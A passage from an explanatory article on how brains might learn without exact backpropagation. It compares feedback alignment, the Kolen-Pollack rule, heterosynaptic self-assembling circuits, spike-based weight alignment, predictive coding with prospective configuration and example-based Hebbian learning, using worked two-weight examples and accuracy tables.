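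These results considerably weakened the weight transport objection, but they didn't hold up as well on harder images in 2018 tests by Hinton and others. The theory is also more complicated than the two-weight chain suggests. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) analyzes two-layer networks with many more neurons than the task requires. In these networks, the forward weights align with the random feedback only if training includes regularization, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

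Weight decay also makes an older idea work. In 1994 John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed letting the backward weights learn too. Under the Kolen-Pollack rule, a forward weight and its backward partner receive the same change at every step, and both decay at the same rate. If they start at 2 and −1, their difference is 3. Only the decay affects this difference, because the shared changes cancel out. At 1% a step, the difference falls to about 1.1 after 100 steps and to practically nothing after 1,000. The two weights end up equal without either synapse needing information about the other's weight. However, the two synapses have to make identical changes, and the circuit has to pair them up beforehand.

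### A rule with two signals

Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio argue in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) that all these methods are versions of one rule. The rule is a form of heterosynaptic plasticity, in which the change at one synapse depends on activity at other synapses of the same neuron.

Consider a group of neurons with two sets of inputs. The ordinary inputs have activities a and weights W, and they produce a sum p in each neuron. At another moment, a different set of inputs with activities s and weights V produces a sum q. Then

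change in W = η × q × a − γ × W

change in V = η × p × s − γ × V

where γ is the rate of weight decay. Each set of weights changes according to its own senders' activity and the sum that the other set produced. The crossing over is essential. If W changed in proportion to p × a, this would be plain Hebbian plasticity, and the weights would either grow without limit or die away.

The first line describes backpropagation if q is the error that backpropagation would have computed. It also describes feedback alignment if the feedback weights are frozen. The surprising claim is that q tends to become something like the right error by itself. The argument for this claim has two parts.

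The first is what Ziyin and colleagues call heterosynaptic stability. Suppose V has stopped changing, so that growth and decay balance. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to p, and Vᵀ for the table of weights V read in the opposite direction. Setting η to 1 for simplicity:

p × s = γ × V (the balance)

s = φ × Vᵀ × g, where φ = γ / (g · p) (multiply both sides by g and rearrange)

q = V × s = φ × (V × Vᵀ) × g

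So the teaching signal q is the gradient g multiplied by a single number φ and by a matrix, V × Vᵀ. The matrix acts as a learning rate that differs from one direction to another. It can bend the path away from the steepest descent but can't turn it uphill, because its effect on the loss is the squared size of Vᵀ × g, which is never negative. Engineers often use matrix learning rates, including in Adam, one of the most popular training methods. In this theory the matrix is made of synapses, so the network learns its own learning rate.

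The neurons go down the gradient if the consistency score φ is negative and up if it is positive. The sign of φ depends on g · p, which measures how scaling up the whole group's activity affects the loss. For the network to learn, the sign must be the same everywhere, a condition that Ziyin and colleagues call dynamical consistency.

The two-weight chain meets the condition. At the output, the gradient is −1 and the activity is 1, so the product is −1. At the hidden neuron, the gradient is −2 and the activity is 0.5, so the product is again −1. The products match because doubling the hidden neuron's activity doubles the output. The same holds in any layered network of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero otherwise. With other kinds of neuron, different layers can initially work against each other.

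The overall sign depends on the output, where a special group of neurons, called the root node, delivers the error. Weight decay keeps the output slightly short of its target, so scaling up the activity would lower the loss, which makes the score negative there. Given consistency, the score is negative in every layer.

However, the algebra doesn't depend on g being the gradient of the loss. The same steps work for any list of numbers whose product with p isn't zero, so the result proves less than it seems to. If V is exactly stable for a single example, q points along p, the neurons' existing activity. Strengthening that activity reduces the loss when φ is negative, but perhaps only slightly. Learning anything complicated requires feedback that carries different information for different examples, with V stable only on average. The evidence that this happens comes from simulations.

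Because of this resemblance to existing activity, a neuroscientist recording from such a network would often see what looks like Hebbian plasticity. Textbooks usually treat Hebbian plasticity as the mechanism of learning and heterosynaptic plasticity as a stabilizer that keeps Hebbian changes from growing without limit. Ziyin and colleagues suggest the reverse, that two-signal changes do the learning and Hebbian changes are a by-product.

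### Random wiring, staircases and evolution

Most of the simulations used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories. In one experiment, Ziyin and colleagues built 100 networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and gave each possible connection a 70% chance of existing. They used a type of neuron that doesn't guarantee consistency. At the start, the layers differed in direction, and the weight changes had no correlation with the true gradient. In all 100 networks, the layers' directions came to match during training, and the correlation rose well above zero.

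A second experiment replaced each neuron's smooth response curve with a staircase. A staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the slope in backpropagation's error formula is zero and only the last layer learns. The two-signal rule never uses that slope, and it trained the staircase network nearly as well as a smooth one, even with only about four steps per unit of input. This bears on the objection about spikes, which have no usable slope either. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, though, because the experiment tested it only against unmodified backpropagation. Engineers who train spiking networks with backpropagation routinely substitute a smooth slope in the backward pass, as Ikemoto (2026) explains in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*.

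The group also trained networks with a visual channel and an auditory one, which carried only noise, and swapped the two partway through. Networks swapped early learned as well as they would have without the swap, while those swapped late lost accuracy and didn't fully recover. Real brains behave similarly. Surgeons have redirected the visual input of newborn ferrets to the auditory pathway, and the animals learned to see with it, but such flexibility declines after a critical period early in life.

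In one simulation, gradient learning arose from evolution. Each network had four neurons and had to learn to compute x1 + 0.2 × x2. Two neurons received the inputs, one gave the output, and the fourth fired in proportion to the error. Every neuron could fire at most twice, and each connection changed in proportion to the sender's first activity times the receiver's last. This rule was Hebbian when the receiver fired once, but could combine two signals when it fired twice. Evolution added and removed connections at random and kept the networks with the lowest loss after brief training. Over 200 generations, the share of neurons with two-signal updates rose from about half to about 90%, and the weight changes came to resemble the true gradient, even though selection did not measure it. Networks of 100 neurons showed the same trend.

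Ziyin and colleagues conclude that "gradient computation may be extremely easy and common in nature", but one of their experiments suggests a limit. They tried many ways of connecting the layers that carry feedback to the layers that process the image. With ReLU neurons, most arrangements did about equally well. With neurons that output only a sign, which aren't consistent by design, accuracy ranged from 10%, no better than guessing, to about 40%. So wiring can matter a great deal when consistency has to emerge, and the group says it doesn't yet understand how it emerges.

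### The self-assembling motif

In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2026), Liao, Ziyin and colleagues work out one particular circuit in detail. A specific circuit is easier to compare with a brain or a benchmark than a general theory of almost any circuit. They posted a first version in 2024 under a different title, and *PNAS* published the finished paper on October 9, 2026. They use the name Self-Assembling Learning for the general problem of how a learning system could put itself together, and they call their solution the Self-Assembling Motif.

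Liao and colleagues object that earlier work explains how a given circuit learns but not how the circuit arose. Feedback alignment and the Kolen-Pollack rule both require each forward neuron to already have its own partner in the backward pathway. "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect," Liao told Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*. Liao and colleagues don't accept evolution as a sufficient answer, because it would explain any circuit equally well and so gives no reason to expect one rather than another. They want a process that would lead to the circuit from a random starting point.

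The motif has two streams of neurons. An ascending stream processes the input, and a descending stream carries the error back from the output. Between one layer and the next there are four sets of connections:

- ascending to ascending
- descending to descending
- ascending to descending
- descending to ascending

Connections within a stream drive their targets. Connections between streams affect only learning, because otherwise the error would contaminate what the network perceives, and loops between the streams could amplify activity out of control. All four sets start out random, and all four follow essentially the same rule:

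change in a weight = η × sender's activity × signal reaching the receiver through its other connections − γ × weight

The two sets of cross-connections line up for the same reason as in the Kolen-Pollack rule. A connection from an ascending neuron to a descending one and the reverse connection both change according to the product of the same two activities. If their learning rates are equal, these changes leave the difference between the two connections the same, and decay removes any initial difference. But forward neurons don't have to be paired with particular neurons in advance, and the streams can differ in size, because the cross-connections run from every neuron to every neuron and their pattern is learned.

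Once the cross-connections have aligned, the main theorem gives the change in the ascending weights as

change in W = η × H × (change that backpropagation would make) − γ × W + R

Here H is a matrix learning rate built from the descending-to-ascending connections, and R is an approximation error. The size of R depends on how closely the route back through the descending stream matches backpropagation's route. Liao and colleagues proved that the cross-connections align, but not that the two routes match. In successful runs the mismatch usually shrinks in most layers. They also show a run with four hidden layers in which training broke down and the mismatch grew, even though the cross-connections stayed well aligned. Different learning rates can often prevent this, but nobody can yet predict when it will happen. The theorem therefore shows that the circuit follows a version of the gradient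 if the two routes match, and the evidence that they do is experimental.

The accuracies on seven image tasks, in percent and averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | Self-assembling motif | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Kolen-Pollack rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 51.91 | 50.36 | 47.85 | 48.16 |
| Photographs (STL-10) | 41.50 | 41.00 | 39.29 | 40.32 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.85 | 98.44 | 97.80 | 98.45 |
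| Clothing | 88.86 | 88.63 | 85.41 | 88.52 |
| House numbers | 78.50 | 78.20 | 78.03 | 78.20 |
| Tissue samples | 70.23 | 70.11 | 69.90 | 69.51 |
| Chest X-rays | 73.21 | 73.26 | 70.44 | 71.03 |

The motif beat backpropagation on six of the seven tasks, though mostly by less than half a point. This is good evidence that the circuit loses little on small problems, but the scores are too low to show that it is a better learning rule.

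Image networks trained with backpropagation exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the simple networks in this comparison classify about half the photographs correctly. The motif also benefited from extra weights and tuning. It did best when the descending stream had five to eight times as many weights as the ascending one, and Liao's group searched 64 combinations of learning rates. The best settings usually gave the two sets of cross-connections different rates, but the theorem assumes equal ones, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the best results. The difference probably does little harm, because both sets still change in the same direction.

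A further test shows that accuracy improves when the extra connections can also change. When only the ascending weights could change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40%, the same as for a network with no nonlinear neurons. Letting the descending-to-ascending connections change too raised it to roughly 46%, and the network matched backpropagation only when all four sets could change.

### Spike-based alignment learning

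A team led from the University of Bern has approached the matching problem differently. Its method, Spike-based Alignment Learning, starts with a circuit for backpropagation and gives the backward connections a way to copy the forward ones. It shares the abbreviation SAL with MIT's Self-Assembling Learning but little else, since the MIT group wants the whole learning circuit to emerge.

Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, start from two neurons, A and B, connected to each other. Suppose the connection from A to B is strong and the one from B to A is weak. Noise also makes both neurons fire at random. B tends to fire soon after A does, while A responds to B later or not at all. The timing of the spikes therefore shows which connection is stronger, and both synapses can detect this because each has A's spikes on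 one side and B's on the other.

The rule reverses the usual Hebbian one. A synapse weakens when its sender fires just before its receiver and strengthens when the receiver fires first, and the effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows. When two neurons are connected in both directions, the sender of the stronger connection often fires just before its receiver, so that connection weakens. The same spikes are in the opposite order for the weaker connection, so it strengthens, and the two converge on a strength in between. If only the backward synapse follows the rule, it changes until it matches the forward one, which is what backpropagation needs. Without noise the method would fail, because a weak synapse on its own would rarely make its target fire.

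An earlier paper, *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019), also used spikes to work out the correct backward weights, and improved on feedback alignment in several image tasks. Its method needs separate periods of special stimulation, while the Bern rule can in principle run during ordinary learning.

An earlier version of the Bern work, *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025), includes a test very similar to the two-weight chain with b = −1. In a chain of two simulated cortical neurons, random feedback started with the wrong sign about half the time. In those cases, feedback alignment often drove the forward weights away from their targets, and the loss stayed high. With spike-based alignment, the forward weight also moved the wrong way at first, but the feedback weight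 crossed zero after about five passes through the data, and the network recovered.

The same work shows a weakness in the Kolen-Pollack rule, which relies on separate synapses making matching changes. Real synapses respond to the same activity by different amounts. When Gierlich and colleagues built this variation into a network of seven neurons, the rule did best with its decay almost switched off, so it was barely operating. Spike-based alignment kept correcting the mismatch. This matters for the MIT motif too, because the proof that its cross-connections align also relies on matching changes.

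Backpropagation was the most accurate method on three sets of images, followed by spike-based alignment, the Kolen-Pollack rule slightly behind it, and then feedback alignment. The experiment only partly tested a spiking network, because a conventional network learned the images while a separate spiking network aligned the feedback for its last three layers. The program copied weights between the two networks before each phase. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the Bern group, said in the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) that "our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers". The team hopes to explain how brains might learn and to build chips that use less energy.

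Ikemoto independently developed a related method that estimates each forward weight from how random fluctuations in one neuron affect the next, then uses the estimates to send errors backward. On a subset of the handwritten digits, it came within two percentage points of backpropagation in networks with up to four hidden layers. Noise is plentiful in the brain, so these methods make weight transport look much less like a fatal objection. However, they make backpropagation more plausible rather than replacing it with something simpler.

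### Is the rule simpler than backpropagation?

The two-signal rule is about as short as backpropagation, is more local, and requires less specific wiring, but it takes more computation because a second stream with its own weights has to learn alongside the first. The MIT group cares most about the wiring and has a strong case there, because its networks need no matched weights, no paired neurons and no calculation of slopes in the feedback pathway.

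The motif still requires some structure, because it assumes two streams whose cross-connections can guide learning but not drive activity. Liao and colleagues argue that any brain with stable perception would need something like this anyway, and that development could supply such a simple plan. They also point to networks that learned without separate streams, but those are the small evolved networks described above, which had at most 100 neurons and a very easy task. The forward activity must also come before the error, so each synapse has to keep a trace of the earlier activity. No version runs continuously yet.

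The bigger assumption is that the error is supplied from outside. In all these simulations, something other than the learning rule compares the output with the right answer and delivers the difference separately to each output neuron. That difference is already the gradient of the loss at the output. The local rule does the hard part of credit assignment, which is spreading the gradient through the network, but it doesn't create the gradient. Both MIT papers suggest that the front of the cortex might supply the error, without saying where it would get the right answer. Backpropagation also needs an error from outside, so this is no reason to prefer it over the local rule. But it does mean that gradient learning has not grown out of local plasticity alone.

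Most of the networks also have only three or four hidden layers and sort small images into about ten categories, whereas equilibrium propagation has already worked on full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. Small errors in the feedback can build up from layer to layer, as the bound on R in the MIT theorem allows, so success at this depth is weak evidence about much deeper networks.

Neuroscientists could test the specific circuit more easily than the general theory. The motif predicts that all four sets of connections exist in the cortex and change during learning, while feedback alignment requires only the forward ones to change. If the feedback synapses in some part of the cortex were fixed, that would count against the motif there but not against the general theory, which allows either set of weights to stay fixed and works with almost any wiring. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that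 anatomy can show little more than whether the two-signal connections exist, and that noisy recordings could hardly distinguish ordinary gradient descent from a version with a matrix learning rate.

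## The view that brains settle their activity first and change connections afterward

In the MIT group's proposal, errors are kept away from the neurons that process the input, so that learning can't disturb perception. Predictive coding instead lets errors change activity throughout the network. When an outcome differs from the prediction, neurons first adjust their activity to fit the outcome as well as they can, and the connections change afterward. Some researchers regard this as a way for neurons to carry out backpropagation. A group at the University of Oxford argues that it is a different principle, and that it produces better learning under the conditions animals face.

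### Activity first, then weights

Predictive coding became influential as a theory of vision. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, which sends up only the part the prediction missed. When modelers train a network to give correct answers, they usually reverse the direction, so that each layer predicts the next one on the way to the output.

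Every neuron past the input then has an activity and a prediction of that activity, based on the layer before. The energy adds up the squared differences:

error = activity − prediction

E = ½ × sum of all the squared errors

Activity and weights both change in whatever direction lowers E, but at very different speeds. Activity settles quickly while the weights hold still, a separation that Montanari and colleagues describe as central to energy-based models. (The same sum is a simple case of the quantity in Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a much broader theory of living things.)

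In the two-weight chain, only the hidden neuron has to settle. As before, the input is 1, w1 is 0.5, w2 is 2 and the target is 2. The energy is

E = ½ × (h − w1 × x)² + ½ × (t − w2 × h)²

The forward pass sets the hidden neuron to its predicted value, 0.5, and predicts an output of 1. The output neuron is then held at the outcome, 2. The output error is now 1, the hidden error is 0, and the energy is 0.5.

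In the first stage, the hidden neuron moves to lower the energy:

change in h = step size × (w2 × output error − hidden error)

The output error pulls h up, and the hidden neuron's growing error pulls it back down. With a step size of 0.1, h goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85, halving the remaining distance each time, and settles at 0.9. There the hidden error is 0.4 and the output error is 0.2, so the two pulls cancel. The energy has fallen to 0.1 with no change in the weights.

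In the second stage, the weights change:

change in a weight = η × error of the receiving neuron × activity of the sending neuron

The product is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for w1 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for w2. At a learning rate of 0.5, w1 rises to 0.7 and w2 to 2.09, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.14. Backpropagation reduced the loss to about 0.16 in one step at a rate of 0.1.

The second stage is fully local. The first is less local because the output error has to return to the hidden neuron through a connection of strength w2, which again requires weight transport.

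### When the gradients match

Whittington and Bogacz found in 2017 that a layered predictive coding network can make nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020; published in *Neural Computation* in 2022) extended the result to any calculation made of differentiable steps. The argument works backward from the output, where the error is the gradient apart from its sign. Once activity has settled, a neuron's error equals the sum of the errors of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight and a slope. Backpropagation uses the same formula, so if the errors in one layer match backpropagation's, those in the layer before should match too.

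Millidge and colleagues also built predictive coding versions of several standard networks. Their accuracy was practically the same as with backpropagation on three sets of small color images and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works. Some readers concluded that predictive coding and backpropagation are a single algorithm running on different hardware.

The chain shows why that claim is too strong. The settled errors satisfy backpropagation's formula, since 0.4 is 2 × 0.2. But as the network settled, the output error shrank from 1 to 0.2 and the hidden activity changed. The table compares how much each method would increase the two weights, before multiplying by a learning rate.

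| Method | Hidden error | Push on w1 | Push on w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predictive coding, settling freely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Predictive coding, predictions fixed | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Backpropagation changes w1 four times as much as w2, while free settling changes it only about 2.2 times as much, so no single learning rate can make the two methods' updates match.

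The last row depends on the fixed prediction assumption, under which the network freezes every prediction at its forward-pass value while the activities change. The predicted output stays at 1 however far h rises, so the output error also stays at 1, and h climbs to 2.5, where its own error is 2. To change w2 correctly, the synapse then has to use the hidden neuron's old activity of 0.5 instead of its current 2.5. The network can also match backpropagation by pulling the output only very weakly toward the target, as in equilibrium propagation, or by stopping early. According to the review *Predictive Coding* (2021), the first update step equals backpropagation's even without fixed predictions.

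In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) tested the method without these special conditions. A five-layer network learned to read handwritten digits about as well as with backpropagation, although its weight changes did not match the true gradients. With small steps and more than 100 rounds of settling, the changes in the last two layers came close to the true gradients, but those in the first two were still quite different. With large steps, the activity never settled. A six-layer network for small color photographs failed to learn, and its loss kept growing.

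More settling would not have closed the gap. Rosenbaum shows that the chain rule would yield backpropagation's gradients only if every hidden neuron's activity equaled its prediction, but then every hidden error would be zero and the network would have nothing left to learn. Holding the predictions at their forward-pass values does give an exact match, but Rosenbaum says the procedure is then algorithmically the same as backpropagation, and asks why anyone should consider it more plausible in a brain. The neurons would have to remember their forward-pass values while their activity changed, and the need to store activity is an old objection to backpropagation. Zahid, Guo and Fountas added in 2023 that none of the existing variants of predictive coding could run faster than backpropagation.

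The mathematics of Millidge and colleagues still holds after these critiques, but only for special cases. The critiques undermine the claim that predictive coding and backpropagation are one algorithm, because the two match only when modelers restrict the settling that distinguishes predictive coding. They also weaken the link to neuroscience. Rosenbaum found that large prediction errors in these networks do not necessarily correspond to surprising features of the input, so finding neurons that respond to surprise would not show that the brain learns this way.

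### The bear at the river

In 2024, Song, Millidge and colleagues treated the mismatch as an advantage in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. Earlier modelers had tried to suppress the shift in activity because it made the approximation to backpropagation less accurate. Millidge had led the work on matching gradients, but he now argued that letting activity settle freely is better. In their account, which the Oxford group calls prospective configuration, neurons first take on the activity they ought to have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent.

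The group's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

In the simulation, one input neuron stands for the sight of the river. It feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds two outputs, one for the sound and one for the smell. The input and all three weights are 1, so both predictions are 1. The target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, and the learning rate is 0.2.

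Under backpropagation, the error is −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell, and the hidden neuron receives an error of −1. The connections from the sight to the hidden neuron and from the hidden neuron to the sound both drop to 0.8. The connection to the smell does not change, because the bear predicted the smell correctly. But that prediction also depends on the shared connection from the sight, so the bear now expects the smell less.

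The gradient gives the effect of changing each weight while the others stay the same. Here two weights on the path to the sound change at once, and nothing compensates for their effect on the smell. Backpropagation corrects the smell only on a later visit, after that effect has produced an error.

In predictive coding, that error appears before any weight changes. With the outputs held at 0 and 1, the hidden neuron settles at 2/3. The predicted smell is then only 2/3, which leaves an error of +1/3 at the smell neuron. When the weights change, the connection to the smell neuron therefore rises to 1.04, while the other two fall to 0.93 and 0.91.

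| Prediction on the next visit | Sound of water | Smell of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one backpropagation update | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one predictive coding update | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Predictive coding also reduced the expected sound by less, so part of the difference comes from its smaller step. But for every 0.1 drop in the expected sound, the expected smell fell by about 0.056 under backpropagation and 0.017 under predictive coding. Over repeated silent visits, the expected smell falls to a low of about 0.76 with backpropagation and 0.93 with predictive coding, then recovers in both. Song and colleagues argue that the temporary loss matters because an animal may have to act on its expectations at any moment. For example, a bear with a weaker expectation of salmon might walk past the river.

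### Tests of interference, forgetting and few examples

Song and colleagues measure interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the outputs move and the direction straight to the target. A value of 1 means no interference. In the first step of the bear example, target alignment is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding. In a network with no hidden layer, it is 1. In random networks with up to 25 layers, it fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under predictive coding.

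Most of the learning tests used small pictures of clothing in ten categories, under conditions meant to resemble an animal's life:

- The network learned from one picture at a time, instead of averaging over a batch.
- It learned from only a few pictures in each category.
- It alternated between two tasks with five categories each, switching after every four updates and using the same five outputs for both.
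- It had to cope with a changing world, in which the meanings of five of the ten outputs were shuffled after every 64 passes through the data.

Predictive coding did better on all four, averaged over ten runs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. When alternating between tasks, it forgot less of the old task and relearned the current one faster. Its advantage was especially large in the changing world. It also did better on the color photographs of CIFAR-10 and on three simple control problems, with three runs of each.

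These results are consistent, but the networks were tiny, typically with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues chose that size because very large networks classify more than 95% of the clothing correctly whichever learning rule is used, which would leave no difference to measure. The choice is reasonable, but it means the advantage appears where capacity is scarce, and engineers can often avoid that scarcity by using a bigger network.

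To save time, the program in the photograph test changed the weights at each of 16 settling steps instead of waiting for the activity to settle. Backpropagation also got 16 updates per batch to keep the comparison fair. Predictive coding behaves much like backpropagation early in settling, so this test provides little evidence about the benefit of settling first.

### Comparisons with people and rats

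The behavioral evidence depends on neurons that are silent when the network makes a prediction. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the sending neuron's activity during the forward pass, so connections from a silent neuron can't change. In predictive coding, the outcome can activate that neuron while the network settles, and its outgoing connections can then change.

In one experiment, 24 people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. After a period without pushes, the experimenters paired a background with a push in each test and measured how much people's compensation on blue trials had changed. It changed substantially after a red background with the push previously used for blue, and by more than after a blue background with the push previously used for red. People seem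 to have inferred the blue situation from the push alone.

Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The push activated the hidden neuron for the blue situation through connections learned earlier, so that neuron's weights could change, whereas with backpropagation they did not. Larger, fully connected networks showed the same difference.

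*Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also simulated an experiment on fear in rats. The rats learned to associate an electric shock with a noise and a light. Some of them then saw the light repeatedly without a shock. Their fear of the light faded, as expected, but their fear of the noise grew, which the standard theory of conditioning does not predict. The energy equations suggest how this could happen if each signal has its own hidden neuron. The missing shock produces a negative error at the output, which pushes the activity of the idle noise neuron below zero. The change in that neuron's connection to fear is the product of the error and the neuron's activity, both negative, so the connection gets stronger.

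The third comparison used brain scans of 16 people choosing between two options. One option gave a reward more often than the other, and occasionally the better option became the worse one. When people lost and then switched options, a signal of expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was higher on the next trial. A loss on one option had apparently raised their estimate of the other. A network with a single hidden neuron representing which option was better reproduced this when its activity settled before its connections changed, but not when it learned by backpropagation.

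It is impressive that one mechanism covers three such different cases, which researchers had previously explained with more abstract models. But the fits are less demanding than they sound. For the movement task, Song and colleagues tried 75 combinations of settings and a scaling factor to match four average values. Backpropagation had the same freedom and still failed, so the comparison is some evidence for predictive coding. However, the backpropagation network was small and received the push or the loss only as a target for learning. Backpropagation could also train a network to take the outcome as an input and infer the situation from it without any further weight changes. The data therefore support the idea that brains use outcomes to revise their picture of the situation before learning from them, but they are weaker evidence that each synapse follows the predictive coding rule.

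### Settling time and error neurons

Settling takes a lot of computation. Millidge and colleagues used 100 to 200 steps for each batch, each requiring about as much computation as a backward pass, and their image networks took roughly 100 times as much computation as backpropagation. Rosenbaum used only 20 steps on the digits, and training took 31 seconds instead of 8. In the Oxford group's tests, settling usually stopped after about 60 steps.

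The usual reply is that a brain would avoid this slowdown because its neurons all settle at once. Analog chips might do the same. (Song, Millidge and Bogacz own shares in Fractile, a company that designs AI chips.) Another remedy is to change the weights after every settling step, which makes the method about as fast as backpropagation but also more like it at the start. The changing world poses a further problem for a living brain, because the Oxford theory assumes that activity settles while the stimulus is still present.

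O'Reilly doubts that the cortex could keep separate error neurons, and he finds no significant evidence that it does. He also objects to Rao and Ballard's version, in which only errors travel upward past the first layer, because higher areas of the cortex clearly represent what is present and not just what was unexpected. This objection applies less to the networks in Song's tests, which also pass ordinary activity forward.

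Prospective configuration could still be correct even if O'Reilly is right about error neurons, because Song and colleagues found the same effect in other energy-based networks, including the one O'Reilly derived in 1996. In his two-phase model, the hidden neuron's activity also moved from 0.8 to 1.1 before any weight changed. The main disagreement is over whether that shift is a convenient way to approximate backpropagation or an improvement on it.

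The need for backward connections to match forward ones is a smaller problem. In a predictive coding network, the forward and backward weights between two neurons receive the same change, so weight decay can make them equal, as in the Kolen-Pollack rule.

Evidence from larger networks favors staying close to backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size photographs, but they nudged its output slightly toward the target, as in equilibrium propagation. Song's networks set the output directly to its target, a method that did worse than nudging in Kerjan's tests on harder images. So the benefits of full settling have not yet been shown at the scale where predictive coding has worked best.

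### Hebbian learning from good examples

A more radical hypothesis also puts the right activity in place before changing any connections, but it dispenses with errors deep in the network. In example-based Hebbian learning, some other source, called the example generator, makes the output neurons produce the desired behavior. The generator might be a teacher whom a child copies, or the child's own deliberate thought. Meanwhile a second network is also active, and plain Hebbian plasticity links its activity to the output:

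change in a weight = λ × activity of the sending neuron × desired activity of the receiving neuron

One example can be enough for the network to learn the desired output. Suppose two sending neurons are both at 1, the desired output is 3 and λ is ½. If both weights start at zero, each becomes 1.5, and the same input now produces 3 without the generator.

In one simulation, a humanoid figure learned an approximate backflip from a single demonstration, a 1.25-second sequence of forces at six joints. In another, a network of 10,000 neurons received patterns for the 26 letters once, in order. When given the pattern for "a" again, it reproduced rough copies of the rest. Proponents argue that learning from one example resembles how people learn most of what they know, in small steps that others can explain to them. They add that few synapses change at a time. If 1% of neurons are active, a single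 example alters about 0.01% of the possible connections, which should limit interference with older memories.

The rule keeps changing the weights even after the output is correct. In the calculation above, showing the same example again would double the weights and raise the output to 6, whereas an error-driven rule would leave the weights unchanged. Preventing this growth would require another mechanism, such as a limit on weights.

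The bigger difficulty is where good examples come from. The programmer worked out the backflip by hand, and none of the simulations shows this kind of learning mastering a complex task. O'Reilly calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" for training deep networks, because it only picks up which neurons tend to be active together. This objection has less force at the output, where the example generator supplies the right activity directly. But no teacher can show a baby's visual cortex what its neurons should do when a face appears. Proponents attribute the most advanced human learning to an inner model of the world that can generate imagined examples, but a brain would first have to learn that model.

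## The view that the learning rule is replaceable

O'Reilly, the MIT group and the Oxford group disagree about which learning rule the brain uses, but they all assume that the rule matters a great deal. Other researchers think it matters much less, because a network's abilities come from its objective, architecture, data and size. They see backpropagation as a convenient way to reach a low loss, and think any other rule that reached it would produce much the same network.

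People often conflate the claim that other learning rules would find equally good networks with the claim that they would do so without requiring impractical resources. Most of the evidence concerns only the first claim.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but then a more general method with much more computation overtook these programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. General methods also prevailed in Go 20 years later, with the help of learning from self-play, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that researchers should give their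 programs general methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made, and that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

According to Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", the methods that won were those that turned extra computation into better performance, and learning rules differ greatly in how well they do that. By that standard, backpropagation has a strong point in its favor because it needs little computation to find a gradient. The essay never mentions backpropagation or gradients, so readers can easily mistake it for a claim that any learning method will do.

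In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though, Sutton objected that language models learn to imitate what people have written, have no real goal against which to judge their actions, and do not keep learning from experience once in use. Most of this criticism concerns objectives and data, but part of it concerns the learning rule. Sutton also worked on a 2024 study in *Nature*, led by Shibhansh Dohare, of networks that had to learn one task after another. With ordinary backpropagation, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. To prevent this, Dohare's team kept backpropagation but continually reset a small fraction of little-used neurons to random weights. They concluded that gradient descent was not enough by itself and needed a random component.

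### The argument from volume

A large network can usually fit its training data with a vast number of different weight settings. Some of these settings generalize, meaning they also work on new examples, while others amount to memorization. The conventional explanation for why trained networks generalize is that gradient descent is biased toward the settings that do. The volume hypothesis is that these settings make up most of the settings that fit the training data. If so, almost any method that fits the data will find one that generalizes.

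To see how this could be true, imagine a network with 20 weights, each either +1 or −1. Suppose a simple pattern needs particular values for five weights and leaves 15 free, while a complicated pattern needs them for 15 and leaves five free. Then 2¹⁵ (32,768) settings of the weights produce the simple pattern and 2⁵ (32) produce the complicated one, so a random guess is 1,024 times as likely to produce the simple pattern. If the patterns in real data also tend to be simple, guessing will favor networks that generalize.

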